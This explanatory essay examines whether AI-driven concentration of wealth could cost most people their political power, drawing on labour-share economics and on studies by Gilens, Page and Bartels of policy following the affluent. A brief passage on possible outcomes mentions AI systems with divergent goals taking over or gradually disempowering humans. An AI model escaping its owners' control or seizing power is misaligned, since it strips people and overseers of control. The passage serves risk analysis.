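# Unequal political influence and the risk that AI wealth leaves most people without political power

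## The argument and its terms

Political influence is unequal when some people's wishes affect government policy more than others' do. Political scientists have long studied whether rich citizens have more influence than poor ones, mostly by comparing what people told pollsters with what governments later did. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages, more of a country's income may go to the owners of companies, chips and data centres, who may then gain influence over government that everyone else finds hard to reduce. In the most worrying version, most people can still vote but no longer have the power to change what the state does.

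A tax on AI companies' profits is a concrete example of the problem. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, AI companies' revenue and windfall profits (profits far above a normal return). Similar ideas have reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed using technology companies' profits to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill, which would put an excise tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write.

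Most Americans seem to support sharing the wealth from AI. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, found that 65% wanted everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Nearly every group preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Support extends to more drastic measures. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a survey about making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund.

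The size of the majority depends on the question. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the polling firm Verasight gave people a list of policies and told them to tick every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. Only 39.9% ticked a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans. People may leave a box unticked without opposing the policy, so this result does not contradict the other polls, but it suggests that some of the approval is mild. A tougher test comes from CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing AI's gains. In the survey behind its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), respondents read short arguments for and against each idea and then had to choose a side. Of 48 economic policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support.

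Suppose that most owners of AI companies oppose a tax on their profits, and Congress never passes one. The owners may have stopped it, but members of Congress might instead have dropped it because they expected it to drive investment abroad, or because voters who approved of it in a poll cared much more about something else. The words "power" and "representation" are not precise enough to distinguish these cases.

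### Responsiveness, congruence and influence

*Responsiveness* is how much more likely a government becomes to adopt a policy as a group's support for it rises. Researchers estimate it as a slope. *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) relates a legislator's vote Y to constituents' opinion X with an equation of the form Y = α + βX + e, where α is a constant, β is the responsiveness, and e is everything else that affects the vote. If legislators ignored opinion, β would be zero.

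*Congruence* is how often policy matches what a group wants, whatever the cause of the match. In Matsusaka's simplest version, a legislator's vote scores 1 if it matches what most of their constituents want and 0 if it does not, and congruence is the average score.

A government that responds more to changes in opinion can have a policy further from what its citizens want, as Matsusaka shows with an example. Two states each have a minimum wage of $11. In state A, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. In state B, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. State B's responsiveness is perfect because the wage rose by the same amount as the wage citizens want, but it is still $3 too high for them. State A has the minimum wage its citizens want, even though its responsiveness is zero.

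*Influence* is the causal effect of a group's preferences or actions on policy, and neither measure identifies that effect. To establish influence, one has to know what the government would have done if the group had wanted something else or had not acted.

A hypothetical town council must decide whether to keep a swimming pool open, and it considers only the views of affluent residents. The pool has the support of 70% of middle-income residents and 80% of affluent residents, so it stays open. (The difference between two groups' support for the same policy, here ten percentage points, is the *preference gap*.) The pool would have stayed open even if middle-income support had fallen to 30%, but it would have closed if affluent support had collapsed. Middle-income residents therefore have congruence, meaning that the policy matches what they want, but no influence over it. Some political scientists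 call this "democracy by coincidence".

Responsiveness can mislead here too. If the two groups agree on most of the council's decisions, the measures that middle-income residents like will pass more often than the ones they dislike, even though the council is responding only to the other group. A researcher who plotted middle-income residents' support against the council's decisions would therefore find a clear upward slope.

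The affluent might have no influence either, even when policy matches their views. Elected officials tend to have higher incomes and more education than the people they represent, and *On Policy Responsiveness*, by Wlezien, points out that they may already share the views of better-off citizens. Policy would then match those views without officials responding to those citizens. Wlezien adds that the distinction may matter little for counting who wins. It matters a good deal for lasting power, because a group that gets its way by coincidence has no influence to fall back on when officials stop sharing its views, as could happen over a tax on AI profits.

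A California vote shows how hard political influence can be to identify. In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8% to 47.2% after billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that opponents of the tax outspent its supporters ten to one, and that voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on people's financial assets.

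Judged by congruence, majority rule worked as it should, since the law is what most voters chose. Whether the billionaires had influence depends on how people would have voted without the campaign. If the campaign turned a majority for the tax into a majority against it, the billionaires changed the law by changing what the majority wanted, and comparing the law with the vote would not reveal this. If Californians would have rejected the tax anyway, the spending did not change the result. This is plausible, because the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax and warned that it was a bad financial deal for the state. In the same election, voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, after a campaign that cost far less. This suggests that the spending in California may have mattered, but Washington's tax falls on income and California's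 would have fallen on assets, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the spending.

### Who "the rich" are

Arguments about money and politics often slide between groups of people who differ a great deal in what they own and what they want.

The *affluent* are people near the 90th percentile of income. Most of them live on salaries. A dentist might be among them, or a couple who are both experienced engineers. The studies that found that policy follows the preferences of "the rich" are mostly about the affluent, because they are the richest group that ordinary surveys measure well.

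The *very rich* are roughly the top tenth of one percent by wealth, including billionaires. A random survey of 1,000 people would include one such person on average, which is far too few to show what the group thinks. Applying a result about affluent people such as dentists to billionaires assumes that billionaires want similar things and are at least as good at getting them, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

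*Owners* are the people, companies or states that hold the capital that earns AI's profits, such as company shares, chips and data centres. Many of the largest owners are also very rich. The donors opposing California's wealth tax included Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. But a billionaire whose fortune is in farmland is not a significant owner of AI capital, and a nurse whose pension fund holds a small stake in a chip company is technically an owner but has no say in how the company is run. The owners who could plausibly steer a government are those who have a large stake and control how it is used.

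A tax on AI profits could divide wealthy people. An affluent engineer who expects AI to take over her job might support it, a billionaire whose fortune is in farmland might not care, and the founder of an AI company would pay it. Evidence that policy follows the engineer's preferences would therefore not show that it follows the founder's.

### Three possible outcomes

In the mildest outcome, policy favours the rich. For example, taxes on capital are lower and public services more limited than most voters would choose. Elections still decide who governs, and the majority sometimes wins on the issues it cares about most. The bias can be slight or strong, and voters can in principle correct it.

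Under rule by owners, a small group decides the questions that matter to it, and the rest of the population cannot overrule its decisions. This can happen without a coup and while elections continue. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power, "preserving only the façade of democracy". *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes one way this could happen. If AI companies supplied the vast majority of a government's revenue, the government might keep holding elections but cater mostly to the companies.

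The last outcome is that all humans lose control. AI systems would determine what happens, and even their legal owners could no longer direct them. This could happen through a sudden takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. It could also happen step by step as AI replaces humans in society's institutions, a hypothesis called *gradual disempowerment*.

*Disempowerment* means a lasting state in which a group can no longer change policy by voting, striking, protesting or any other means. Rule by owners would disempower the majority, and loss of human control would disempower everyone. A political bias towards the rich, however unfair, doesn't disempower anyone as long as it can be reversed.

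The distinction between rule by owners and loss of human control matters in practice because a measure against one can make the other more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that a single AI developer without competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety, which might lower the risk of an AI takeover, but would also hold a dangerous amount of power over other people. Conversely, fear of AI systems escaping their owners' control might make ambitious people less willing to use them to seize power. Some measures reduce both risks. For example, audits of the goals an AI system actually pursues make it harder for humans or AI systems to tamper with those goals.

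### Five premises

The case for expecting AI wealth to cost most people their political power can be set out in five premises.

1. AI shifts income and wealth towards a small number of owners.
2. Government policy already leans towards the rich.
3. More concentrated wealth makes policy lean further.
4. AI weakens the forces that counter this lean, because governments and firms need people less.
5. Past some point, the majority can no longer reverse the process.

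80,000 Hours argues for a version of every premise except the claim about present policy, which comes from political science. Its account of why governments would need people less starts from self-interest. A government has reasons to look after its citizens even when no election is near, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. If that revenue came from machines instead, governments would have less financial reason to look after citizens. Strikes would also weaken, because withholding labour gives workers no leverage if nobody needs it.

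The premises call for different kinds of evidence, and the quality of that evidence varies. Evidence for the shift of income to owners includes the *labour share* (the part of national income paid to people for their work), company profits, records of who holds the shares, and models of how automation affects wages. Part of this premise is a forecast, so present figures can support it but not settle it. The existing lean in policy is a matter of record. Researchers can take thousands of old survey questions, look up what the government did afterwards, and check whose support was associated with a policy being adopted. It is harder to show that the government's responsiveness to a group reflects that group's influence.

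Testing whether greater inequality makes policy favor the wealthy more requires comparing periods, countries or US states with different degrees of inequality. Studies of how money gains influence, such as what donors and lobbyists get for their spending, also help. This premise could be false even if policy does favor the wealthy. Perhaps a person with $1 billion can already reach every legislator worth reaching, and another $10 billion adds little influence.

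Nobody has direct evidence that AI removes the need for people, because no government has yet been able to do without its citizens' work. The available evidence is by analogy, from states that live off oil instead of taxes and governments that extended the vote when they needed soldiers. The claim about a point of no return is the hardest to test. Majorities have won power back from narrow elites before, but those majorities could usually stop work or fight, and AI might make both useless. 80,000 Hours suggests other reasons a narrow elite's rule might last, including that an AI-run government could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. It also concedes that power might stay widely distributed by default, because competition might put equally good AI in many hands, and because voters, the press and others who have power now will try hard to keep it.

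If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. This calculation is a useful reminder that a chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole, but it is not a good estimate of the risk. The premises are linked, since the same rapid automation that enriched owners would also make workers less necessary. If only the fifth premise fails, political influence becomes more unequal, but a later majority can undo the change. Most people could also lose their power without all five premises being true. If governments stop needing people and the change proves irreversible, this could happen even if no private owner grew rich. Public ownership of AI, one of the options Ramzanali lists, would spread the wealth but still leave a government that could fund itself without its citizens' work.

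## How AI could concentrate wealth

For AI to concentrate wealth, a larger share of a country's income has to go to the owners of machines, and those owners have to be a small group. Ownership is already narrow, since wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place with records. It is less clear that the owners' share will grow, because workers' share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the two centuries in which machines have been spreading.

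### Why the labour share rises or falls

How much AI concentrates wealth depends heavily on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then about 2, and labour's share of income would fall from 60% to about 58%. If firms used only 5% more equipment per worker, an elasticity of about one half, labour's share would rise to about 61%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, it would stay at 60%.

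The same number governs what happens as a country accumulates capital. In the production function that economists usually use for this question,

capital income / labour income = [α / (1 − α)] × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where K is capital, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and α reflects how much of the work machines do. Suppose that capital per worker quadruples, again starting from a labour share of 60%. With σ = 2, capital's income doubles relative to labour's, and the labour share falls to 43%. With σ = 0.5, capital's relative income drops to a quarter of what it was, and the labour share rises to 86%.

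*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel that set off much of the recent debate, uses hammers to explain the low-elasticity case. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is worth little. As a country keeps making hammers, they get cheaper and the labor needed to swing them gets more expensive. But a robot that doesn't need a worker to operate it can keep earning however many other robots there are.

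Past technology has mostly complemented workers, as a hammer does. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) puts the US elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.92. At that value, accumulating capital would by itself have raised labour's share of income slightly. But even if σ stays below 1, labour's share can fall when machines take over tasks that people used to do, which raises capital's weight in production (α). AI could raise α first and σ later, once it can do nearly everything.

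Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so a worker who produces $100 an hour and receives 60% of it earns $60. If automation raises output to $150 an hour and cuts the share to 45%, the wage rises to $67.50. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output enough to more than offset the smaller share.

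I would trust the arithmetic more than the estimate.

In the model, the gain from shifting work to machines depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes if one counts capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall along with the labour share if that share falls because firms have gained the power to overcharge.

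Average wages also hide large differences between workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. In the model, as AI improves, pay for engineers and others who are needed to build it grows faster than the economy. Pay for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but does not replace keeps pace with the economy. Customer service agents, translators and routine coders compete directly with AI, so its price limits their wages, which fall in absolute terms. AI could therefore concentrate income in the hands of some workers, even if owners gained nothing.

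### How much the top 1% could gain

When the rich receive a larger share of capital income than of labour income, a fall in the labour share can raise their share of total income. Suppose, for illustration, that the top 1% receive 8% of all labour income and 35% of all capital income. With a labour share of 60%, they receive 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 35% = 18.8% of total income. If the labour share falls to 30% and these shares stay the same, they receive 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 35% = 26.9%.

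This assumes that the top 1% own the same fraction of AI capital as of everything else, including houses. Company shares are a better guide to who would own AI. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the public shares held by households in 2023. The table applies that figure to the extra capital income only, and also shows a hypothetical 80% for the case where most of the gains go to private companies with few owners.

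| Labour share | Top 1%'s part of the extra capital income | Top 1%'s share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no extra capital income | 18.8% |
| 30% | 35% | 26.9% |
| 30% | 54% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 80% | 40.4% |

The top share here depends as much on who owns the new capital as on how far the labour share falls. Moving from the second row to the last adds 13.5 percentage points to the top share, while halving the labour share with ownership unchanged adds 8.1.

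This can happen without anyone becoming poorer. If national income doubled over the same period, the bottom 99% would have about 66% more income in the 54% case. But total pay would not change, because workers' share of national income would have halved, so a household with average wages and no capital would gain nothing.

### What has been measured so far

The US labour share is at a record low. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which measures only businesses outside farming, puts the share at 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That share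 was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Over the latest year, workers' share fell even though their real hourly pay rose 0.7%, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

It is hard to tell how much of this fall is due to AI. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Autor and Kausik list several other explanations economists have proposed, including globalisation, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. In the eleven other industrialised countries they studied, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, although firms there could buy much the same technology.

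Tariffs complicate the recent figures because customs duties count as part of the value of business output but go to the government, not to wages or profits. When duties surge, the official labour share falls even if owners gain nothing. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes such taxes and finds that the labour share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, then did not decline from ChatGPT's release to the first quarter of 2026. Prakken still expects AI to lower the labour share eventually.

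The official share has fallen by another percentage point since the end of Prakken's data. Duties may explain some of that too, but they cannot explain the 9% rise in corporate profits that Crosby reports for the second quarter of 2026. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and profits can jump for many reasons.

Economists often summarise inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report a US Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and calculate one well over 0.9 for public shares. In 2023, the 9% of households just below the top 1% owned 39% of those shares, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

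Ownership of private companies is probably even more concentrated, and their share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, so founders, early employees and private investors collect most of the gains from that period. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of other capital, partly because so few companies can afford to train the leading models. They add that if a country has no such companies, much of its income from AI may go abroad.

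### The forecast in "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They expect this to stop once machines can produce everything people want, or a close enough substitute for it. They don't say when that will happen.

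Capital would then receive nearly all income. If every kind of capital did equally well, the US Gini for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current Gini for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which aren't used to make chips or robots. They suggest that the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

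The rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, so the wealth gap would keep widening. Fortunes would also change hands less often, because people could no longer build wealth from wages, and new founders could no longer overtake the established rich if AI systems that somebody owned replaced human entrepreneurs. Eventually, almost all wealth would belong to whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or to those of their heirs who saved the most. Trammell and Patel think a global, steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent this.

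Albrecht's main objection is that the capital share can rise without reaching 100%. For capital to crowd out labour entirely, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep accumulating forever. Capital will keep accumulating only if investors can still earn enough, however many machines already exist, to cover the machines' loss of value plus the 3–5% a year that Albrecht assumes savers want. Fast progress makes this harder, because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year, so an owner who wants a 5% return needs them to earn about 35%. Albrecht concedes that robots that build robots cheaply would make this condition easier to meet, but thinks the capital share could well stop at 60%, 70% or 80%.

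Inequality could still rise substantially even if Albrecht is right about the endpoint. In the earlier example, with ownership unchanged, the top 1% would receive 29.6% of income if capital's share were 80%, and 35% if labour earned nothing. The rise from today's 18.8% to 29.6% is two-thirds of the rise to 35%.

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also doubts the scenario, because he finds it implausible that AI could do everything while property law carried on as before. This is a good reason to distrust predictions about whose heirs will own what in a century, but a breakdown of property rights could concentrate wealth further as easily as spread it. Growiec and colleagues mention that AI systems themselves might end up administering the gains.

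Thompson also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines took over most farm labour. But Trammell and Patel's argument does not require every job to disappear, only that people regard the machine-made version of most things as good enough. The argument fails if people, as they get richer, spend a growing part of their income on things they want only from other humans, such as live performance or personal care. Those services would then become the bottleneck, and the labour share could even rise. Nobody can tell from existing data which of these will happen.

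### Competition, falling prices and who keeps the savings

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of one. Training a leading model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its users also supply data that the company can use to improve the model and attract more users.

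In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree that AI tends towards monopoly. Training costs are large in dollars but small relative to the market. On their rough figures, a developer that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running a model could earn more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for rivals. Followers can also catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million (excluding the research that made it possible). Developers also rely less on user data, because they now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which they can create without customers.

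Falling prices fit this account. Goldstein and Salib report that the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens during 2025, even as quality improved. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000%. If those rates are right, the computing cost per unit of AI output fell by almost nine-tenths each year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, writes that they generally cost less than 10% as much per token as the leading models, but warns that developers are releasing fewer of them.

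Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which this competition reduces inequality. The world economy grows 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated 6% of it and take in $10 trillion each, but competition from rivals has cut their profit margins to 1%, about what a US grocery chain earns. Each makes $100 billion a year in profit, and together their profits are 0.06% of world income, so the investors who paid for AI get little of what it produces.

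The argument is weakest on the other 99% of the companies' revenue. In this scenario it pays mostly for computing and energy, so nearly $40 trillion a year would go to suppliers of chips, data centres and power. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models, and that a dominant chip or cloud supplier could capture the surplus. Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. If software can do all mental work, the scarce input is the hardware it runs on, and they expect the share of income going to computing equipment and robots to rise towards 100%.

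Competition between AI companies reduces their owners' income, but it also pushes down pay for the workers AI can replace. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing companies would, so firms adopt it more slowly and replaceable workers' wages fall less. Total output is also lower, and the monopolist keeps a profit that competition would have eliminated.

Some of the gains will go to consumers. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods the railways carried, and little went to railway owners. Cheaper medical advice or software would likewise make people better off in ways that income shares do not show. But it would do less to even out political influence, because free legal advice does not give a household more money to donate to a campaign.

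Pension and index funds offer a more direct way to share the profits. OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026 from investors including the publicly traded companies Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so people who cannot invest in OpenAI directly may still own a small part of it through these funds. For most of them, that part is very small. If AI raised the value of public shares by an average of $10,000 per US household, and ownership stayed as it was in 2023, the average household in the poorer half would gain $200 and the average household in the top 1% would gain $540,000. Household figures can miss shares that pension funds hold for their members, so the true gap may be somewhat narrower.

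## Studies that found policy follows the affluent

Much of the evidence that US policy already leans towards the rich comes from one data set, and *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) gives the fullest account of it. More than 8,250 academic works have cited this line of research, according to *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026). An early article, from 2005, concluded that policy is "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income Americans want when they disagree with the affluent.

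### Matching opinions to outcomes

Gilens collected 1,779 questions from national surveys of Americans conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia. Different surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve relating income to support on each question and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. On 451 questions with identical brackets, these estimates differed from people's actual answers by about two percentage points on average. Research assistants then searched news reports and government records to check whether the government had made each change within four years of the survey.

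Starting from survey questions rather than votes in Congress has the advantage of including popular ideas that Congress never voted on. But pollsters rarely ask about obscure matters such as a tax break for a single company, so the data include little about those.

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × ln[S / (1 − S)]

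Here S is the share of an income group that favours a policy, P is the chance that the government adopts it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope b measures how responsive the government is to the group. If b is 1 and a is zero, P equals S, so a policy that 70% of the group favours has a 70% chance of adoption.

The intercept a gives the chance of adoption when the group is evenly split, since the last term is then zero. For the affluent, a is −0.90, which means a 29% chance. The chance is well below half because any change in federal policy has to get past many obstacles. The government adopted only 48% of the 240 proposals that at least 80% of all respondents favoured.

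Across all the policies, the slope relating support to adoption is 0.31 for people at the 10th income percentile and 0.49 for those at the 90th. If support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rises from 17% to 45%. The same increase in support among the poor raises it from 23% to 41%.

That difference is modest, but agreement between the groups could hide a larger one, as in the swimming pool example. *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)*, Princeton University's summary of the findings, reports that support hardly varied with income on about half the proposals. Rich and poor people agreed even on much of antipoverty policy. Both wanted stronger work requirements and more job training for people on welfare.

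Gilens therefore looked separately at the 723 policies on which support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points. The slope for the affluent was 0.46 on these policies, almost as high as before, but the slope for the poor fell to 0.02.

| Policies | Number | Slope, 10th percentile | Slope, 50th percentile | Slope, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,779 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
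| Poor and affluent disagree | 723 | 0.02 | – | 0.46 |
| Middle and affluent disagree | 322 | – | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Middle and affluent agree, poor disagree | 235 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Middle and poor agree, affluent disagree | 192 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The last row shows that even when the poor and the middle class wanted the same thing, their support had no clear association with what the government did. This is the most troubling result for anyone who expects elections to protect the majority.

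The middle-class results are imprecise, however, because the middle class and the affluent disagreed on fewer than a fifth of the policies. With a standard error of 0.14, the middle-class slope in the 322-policy comparison could plausibly be as high as 0.26, more than half the slope for the affluent. For the poor, the equivalent upper limit is about 0.20. (Enns objects to the whole practice of selecting policies by preference gap.)

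Gilens tested whether policy follows the affluent because poorer people have fewer opinions or hold them less strongly, but neither difference explained the pattern. Education mattered much less than income. Politicians and other elites might also shape the opinions of the affluent rather than respond to them. Gilens thinks this explains some of the association, but that most of it reflects the public's influence on policy. He bases this judgement on several kinds of evidence, since the regressions cannot show which way the influence runs.

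Gilens expects that if policy had responded equally to all income groups, the United States would have had more progressive taxes, stricter regulation of companies and a higher minimum wage, but also less foreign aid and more conservative policies on abortion and gay rights. Social welfare was a partial exception to the bias toward the affluent. On issues such as Social Security and Medicare, poor and middle-income people had powerful allies, including the health care industry and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans.

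The bias also varied over time. *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 2 of 3)* (Social Science Space, 2012) reports that policy matched public opinion more closely, and more equally across incomes, when a presidential election was near or the two parties were evenly balanced. Electoral pressure could therefore reduce the bias, although the summary reports no circumstances in which the middle class had as much influence as the well-off.

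### Adding interest groups

The affluent may have seemed influential only because they agreed with powerful lobbies. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used the same 1,779 policies to compare four theories of who shapes policy. *Majoritarian electoral democracy* holds that average citizens shape policy, because parties compete for the voter in the middle. *Economic-elite domination* holds that people with high incomes or great wealth do. The other two theories give the main role to organised groups. *Majoritarian pluralism* holds that these groups, taken together, represent the public fairly well, while *biased pluralism* holds that business groups dominate.

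People at the median income stood in for average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile for economic elites. The list of interest groups came mainly from *Fortune* magazine's rankings of the most powerful lobbies, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Researchers recorded whether each group favoured or opposed a policy, and how strongly, and then calculated a score:

net alignment = ln(strongly favour + ½ × somewhat favour + 1) − ln(strongly oppose + ½ × somewhat oppose + 1)

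If three groups strongly favour a policy, two somewhat favour it and one strongly opposes it, the score is ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92. The logarithms make each extra group on the same side count for less than the one before. A second strong supporter adds 0.41 to the score, while an eleventh adds 0.09.

The table gives each measure's coefficient when it is the only one in the model and when all three are included. The measures all run from 0 to 1, so these coefficients cannot be compared with the earlier slopes.

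| Measure | Coefficient alone | Variation explained alone | Coefficient with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' preferences | 0.64 | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| Economic elites' preferences | 0.81 | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| Interest groups' alignment | 0.59 | 2.8% | 0.56 |

Each theory looks right when tested alone. In the combined model, the coefficient for average citizens falls almost to zero. With the other two measures held at neutral values, the predicted chance of adoption is about 18% when one in five of the affluent favour a policy, and about 45% when four in five do. For average citizens, it stays near 30% whether few or many of them favour the policy.

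When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions, the coefficients were 0.43 and 0.24, respectively. Individual groups of each type appeared to have about the same influence, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. The groups' combined position had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted (0.04), which counts against majoritarian pluralism. The results best fit a mixture of economic-elite domination and biased pluralism.

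Together, the three measures explain only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. This is compatible with a large effect, because individual yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict. If half of all proposals had an 18% chance of adoption and the other half a 45% chance, knowing which half a proposal belonged to would explain only about 8% of the variation. Still, the affluent were far from dictating policy. Even when they and the interest groups both strongly supported a change, the government made it only about 56% of the time.

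The journalist Ezra Klein described the article as a study of "America's oligarchy", but Gilens and Page called their test "tentative and preliminary". They also stressed that average citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent want them too. The correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.78 after a correction for measurement error, and Enns puts it at 0.94 in the same data. The higher the correlation, the more the near-zero coefficient for average citizens depends on a small number of disagreements between the groups.

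### Whose opinions senators follow

*Economic Inequality and Political Representation* (Bartels 2005) studied legislators instead of policies, so it is a partly independent check. It used a survey from 1988 to 1992 in which 9,253 Americans, at least 150 in every state, placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Bartels divided them into three groups by family income, with cut-offs at $20,000 and $40,000, so the "rich" are nearly a third of the population. Bartels then used a regression to estimate how closely senators' voting records from 1989 to 1994 followed the average ideology of each income group in their state, controlling for the senators' party.

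The estimated weights were 4.15 for high-income opinion, 2.66 for middle-income opinion and −0.33, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for low-income opinion. If middle-income opinion moved from that of Massachusetts, the most liberal state, to that of Arkansas, the most conservative, a senator's voting score would rise by 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same shift in high-income opinion would raise it by 0.39, even though the group is smaller. Party mattered more. A Republican and a Democrat with the same constituents differed by about 0.95.

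Bartels also examined eight important votes, including one in 1989 to raise the minimum wage, and found no detectable sign that senators responded to low-income opinion in any of them. Senators passed the minimum wage increase, so low-paid workers got a policy that benefited them, but there was no sign that their opinions had helped to produce it.

Differences in turnout, political knowledge and contact with senators accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in how senators responded to rich and poor constituents. Campaign donations were a plausible explanation for the rest, but the survey did not cover them. Bartels did not claim to have shown that constituents' opinions caused senators' votes, and noted that senators are affluent themselves. In later work on the House of Representatives, which Enns quotes, Bartels could not rule out that members responded equally to all income groups.

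The Senate result has proved hard to reproduce. Bhatti and Erikson (2008), in *How Poorly are the Poor Represented in the US Senate?*, point out that Bartels's survey had an average of only 48 low-income respondents per state. They estimate that at least half of the measured variation between states in each income group's opinion was sampling error. They got much the same result as Bartels from his survey, but not from two larger sources.

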